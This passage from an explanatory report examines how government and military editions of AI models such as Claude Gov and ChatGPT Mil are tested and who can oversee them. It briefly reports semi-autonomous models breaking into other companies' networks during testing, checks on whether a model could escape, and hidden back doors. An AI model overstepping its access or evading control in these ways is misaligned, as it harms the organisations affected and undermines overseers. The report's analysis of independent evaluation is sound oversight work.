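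Compulsion would also have worked better for some kinds of control than for others. The department already had a running copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so it did not need an order to keep using it. An order could have overridden the two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. Changing what the model refuses would have required a new version, which the department could not have trained without Anthropic's staff. The department would then have had to test that version for hidden flaws, because the staff would have built it under protest.

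## How an edition is tested and who can check it

A test result applies to one particular combination of weights, standing instructions, filters and connected software. A government edition may change all of these, so results for the public version are only a starting estimate, and someone with access to the edition has to repeat the tests.

### Why public results may not carry over

Test results can become outdated when a company changes a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed an update to the system prompt. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, she said the episode showed that a company can nudge a model toward a particular view. If she is right about the cause, testing Grok before the update would not have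 revealed the problem, even though the weights were the same.

Changing the weights can have a larger effect. For example, FitzGerald and colleagues' edits to EdgeRunner's military model reduced its refusals but also lowered its accuracy on some tests. A buyer who relied on the original model's results would have overestimated both.

In their case against Anthropic, government lawyers also drew conclusions about one version from another when they cited the commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those refusals are poor evidence of how Claude Gov responds to a military request.

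More of a commercial model's test results apply to the government edition when only the hosting changes. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, ChatGPT Gov used the same GPT-4o as the commercial product, so the two should have had the same knowledge and trained refusals. Their filters may have differed, because Microsoft's service ran the model for ChatGPT Gov.

For an edition with deeper changes, evaluators would have to measure at least four things again.

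| What to measure | What could have changed it | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Retraining, instructions, filters | Routine requests written by people who do the work, counting both refusals and blocked answers |
| Compliance with prohibited requests | Retraining, instructions, filters, different contract terms | Prohibited requests paired with lawful ones that look similar |
| Accuracy on military material | Retraining, new documents, loss of internet search | Questions with checked answers, drawn from the kinds of document that users have |
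| Behavior when acting through tools | The connected software and what the model may do in it | Whole tasks in a copy of the real system, with a record of every action |

An edition that refuses all 300 prohibited requests in a test could still comply with others. A model that complied with one such request in 100 would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300, so evaluators could not confidently rule out a failure rate of 1%. They would also have to assume that the test prompts resemble what a real user would type.

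Small losses of accuracy matter more when a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task correctly about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 67%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that any one of them spoils the result. A test of single answers would show a drop of only one percentage point, which a buyer might reasonably ignore.

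A model with tools can do things that nobody asked for. The Intercept reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' networks during testing. An air gap would stop a model from reaching those networks, but it would not protect the military systems on the same side of the gap. The model's operators decide what permissions it has on those systems, and the developer may never have tested it with those permissions.

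### What the developers publish

Developers commonly publish a system card with a new public model, a document that describes how they tested the model's abilities, refusals and potential for harm. No system card or safety report appears to be public for Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government or any version on a classified network.

The closest thing to a published test result is Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the statement included no results. In February 2026, OpenAI promised "reliable performance" from ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but the product did not open until more than six months later, so the promise described a goal rather than a finding.

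The Department of War's launch announcement for ChatGPT Mil cites the product's security accreditation but reports no tests of accuracy, refusals or misuse. It does not name the underlying model, so a reader cannot look up that model's system card. More features will follow "over time", according to the announcement, and some could make earlier test results out of date.

Developers and the department have good reasons to keep some results secret. A list of military questions that a model answers badly would help an enemy, as would a description of the prompts that get past its safeguards. But without releasing any prompts, a developer could say which public model an edition came from, which tests the developer repeated and whether the scores rose or fell. The argument for withholding this information is weakest for GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work.

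### What security accreditation covers

ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil. That testing covered some of the model's behavior, since the National Security Agency checks whether a model could escape. But a former official described the roles of that agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency to Nextgov/FCW, and neither role includes checking whether ChatGPT summarizes a maintenance report correctly.

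Impact Level 5, which both ChatGPT and Grok cleared, also covers how well the service protects data. It doesn't test the model's accuracy, so a service could meet the standard even if its model invented regulations.

According to Military Times (2026), a January memorandum made GenAI.mil the Navy's mandatory platform for generative AI and told commands to move to it by April 30. Gemini was then the only model available there. A command that spent the spring learning where Gemini made mistakes would have had to start again with ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, although the platform was the same. Navy guidance also bars personally identifiable and health information from GenAI.mil, so accreditation did not even settle which data people may enter.

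The department's best-known evidence of performance comes from its testimony to Congress in May. It said nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. According to the department, this work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

That would be a large gain, and writing an operations order is real military planning. But the baseline is the department's own estimate of the usual time, not the time a second team took to do the same job without AI. The testimony, as Military Times describes it, includes no error count or grade for the finished order. In a stronger test, experienced planners would grade orders from both teams without knowing which team had used the software. The example also predates the addition of ChatGPT Mil and Grok to the platform, so it is evidence only about Gemini.

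### The department's own evaluations

In addition to Claude's security evaluations, the department and the cloud hosts tested each new model on prompts that imitated real work. The government relied on Anthropic's account of these tests in its own court papers, so both sides accept that the tests took place.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the evaluations "independent", and they were independent of Anthropic, but the department is still the model's customer and user. It has a strong interest in finding out whether Claude misreads a document, but less in finding out whether Claude would help it cross a contractual limit it dislikes.

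None of the results are public. The department's administrative record for the court contained nothing about its ability to test Claude, even though Emil Michael warned of hidden biases and back doors in a memorandum in that record. The record included an outside vendor's preliminary due diligence report, but the court found no evidence there of the risks behind the designation. If the department's tests had found a hidden bias in a working Claude model, it would have had every reason to mention this. Its silence is modest evidence that the tests found nothing so serious, though it may have kept classified results out of the record. No comparable description is public for the OpenAI, Google and xAI models that replaced Claude on classified networks.

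The department also has an office that checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts there in May 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the order reduced authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected in his memorandum that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered.

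The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the consequences in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that some processes had become simpler but that the office had lost capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its 2025 list. With only 30 civilians, the office would have had almost six programs per civilian. Remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented faults. The office also had less access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

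These cuts probably had little direct effect on ChatGPT Mil, because the office oversees weapon programs and ChatGPT Mil is a chatbot for paperwork. They matter more if a language model becomes part of a weapon or targeting system that the office is supposed to assess. The office's staff also worried that the military services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which made the 2025 agreements with the four developers, has the main responsibility for AI in general. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the office both leads the deployment of AI across the department and oversees "Responsible AI", the department's program for keeping AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. It is therefore checking work that it is also trying to speed up. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with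 department’s ambitions*, reported that only three of 10 authorized oversight positions were filled in February 2026.

GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. GAO picked the 10, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The projects included target recognition as well as AI agents, so the survey does not measure specifically how well the department tests language models.

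### Testing under the July 2025 contracts

The test datasets the department may share under these agreements are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a way to score the answers. A developer can use one to discover, for example, that its model confuses two types of radar. But if the developer then trains on the same tasks, a higher score may mean only that the model has memorized them, so the department would have to withhold some tasks for the final test. The provision quoted by The Intercept lists what developers may receive but does not require the department to build such a test.

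The contracts provide for tabletop exercises. In one, officers might talk through a crisis in which the model's summary of a report turns out to be wrong, and discover that nobody had planned to check it against the original. Such an exercise can expose a bad procedure with little effort, but it does not measure how often the model makes mistakes.

In its contracts, the department credited the developers with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and asked them to help it avoid "strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. A company that is already training its next model knows things about it that no outsider can. The department would still have to test the finished model to find out whether the company's forecast was right.

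The contract provisions that The Intercept describes don't set a minimum score for a model or give outside evaluators access. The government blacked out its descriptions of work added in later versions of the contracts, and that work may include more tests. One version of OpenAI's contract, whose status is disputed, combined testing with a goal of "minimal refusal rates", which a model could meet by answering every request.

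In August 2025, soon after the awards, Khlaaf objected that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the four contracts allow, and that independent assessment of a supplier's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Based on the published evaluations, she judged that the four commercial models would probably fall short of the standards for critical military work. She did not name a standard or a score in her published comments, so this judgment is hard to check.

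Khlaaf accepted that some experimental and research contracts might not need such assessments. That exception could cover the July agreements, which were for prototypes. She thought they needed assessment anyway, because the department had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges". The Intercept reported that the prototypes became the basis for tools on classified networks, which supports her view.

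A year later she questioned whether companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks were fit to help build the guardrails. The incidents are a reason for caution about the models, but they are more mixed evidence about the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the failures themselves. An independent evaluator might have found more failures, or might have lacked the access to find any.

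OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, replied by citing the company's red lines and promising to keep working with the department on responsible deployment. He did not address whether somebody independent should check this. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. A department official defended moving quickly, telling Vincent that the department wanted to "experiment, iterate, and deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt." Delay does have drawbacks, and a tool for drafting travel forms needs less scrutiny than one that ranks targets. These are reasons to match the tests to the use, but they do not explain why the results should come only from the supplier and the buyer.

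### What studies of public models can add

The two 2026 studies of military prompts, by FitzGerald and colleagues and by Johns and colleagues, are the closest substitute for a published test of a government edition. Neither graded a complete operational plan or an intelligence assessment, so they are better evidence about refusals and knowledge of the rules than about the quality of staff work.

Tests of public models can show how much an edition's behavior depends on its starting model. Public models differed so widely in how many of the veterans' prompts they answered that two editions with identical retraining could still behave very differently. These tests cannot show where a particular edition falls in that range. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of the prompts, and Claude Gov would not necessarily answer more. Anthropic's claim that Claude Gov refuses less concerns classified material,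 while the veterans' prompts mostly tested whether a model will discuss violence and weapons.

The prompts would be more informative inside the network, where a cleared evaluator could run all 221 on both an edition and its public counterpart and compare the results. With that many prompts, a score of 47% has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, so the test could reliably detect a rise to 60%, but a rise to 50% might be chance. The evaluator would also have to add requests that the model should decline, which both studies left out.

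### Who could check from outside

Several bodies could examine an edition without relying on the developer's claims. They differ mainly in whether they can get access to it and whether outsiders would learn what they found.

| Body | Access now | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department inspector general | A broad legal right to the department's records, including classified ones | The defense secretary can stop some inquiries into operations and intelligence |
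| Congressional committees | Classified briefings, hearings and the power to demand documents | They depend on what the department tells them and have few technical staff |
| GAO | Officials and records, for audits that Congress requests | Its published work covers staffing and procedures, not the editions' answers |
| Cleared independent evaluators | Only by invitation from the department or a contractor | The client decides what they test and publish |
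| Government AI testing bodies | Models that developers choose to submit | No public sign that they have tested a classified edition |

GAO has the best-documented access. Besides its work on the test office and Responsible AI, it reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department. GAO recommended that all four systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, and they agreed. Its investigators have also tested models directly and got attack plans from the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nothing published indicates that they have tried the same prompts on a government edition.

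Outsiders often don't know which uses of AI to check. Most agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in its work on generative AI. The figure of 378 uses came from the department's own officials.

Congress can order an audit, and Senate committees asked for the reviews of both the test office and Responsible AI. Congress has been less effective at getting answers about individual suppliers. Before excluding Anthropic under section 3252, Hegseth had to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed none of these measures, and Congress did not ask for more information, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By August, lawmakers were criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while the White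 House worked with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

An inspector general could investigate more thoroughly than a committee, because investigators can interview the people who use a model and read the logs. Neither the Defense Department's inspector general nor those of the intelligence agencies appear to have published an evaluation of Claude Gov or the models that replaced it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has technical skills that an inspector general's office may lack, but its expertise with a public model would not by itself give it access to a military network.

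An inspector general could bring cleared specialists into the network to run the same prompts on the public model and the edition, and to check both the weights and the answers for hidden behavior. The prompts and detailed results could stay classified. A public summary might report only how often each version refused lawful requests, how often it complied with prohibited ones, and how accurate it was. Nobody outside the government and its contractors can make that comparison now.
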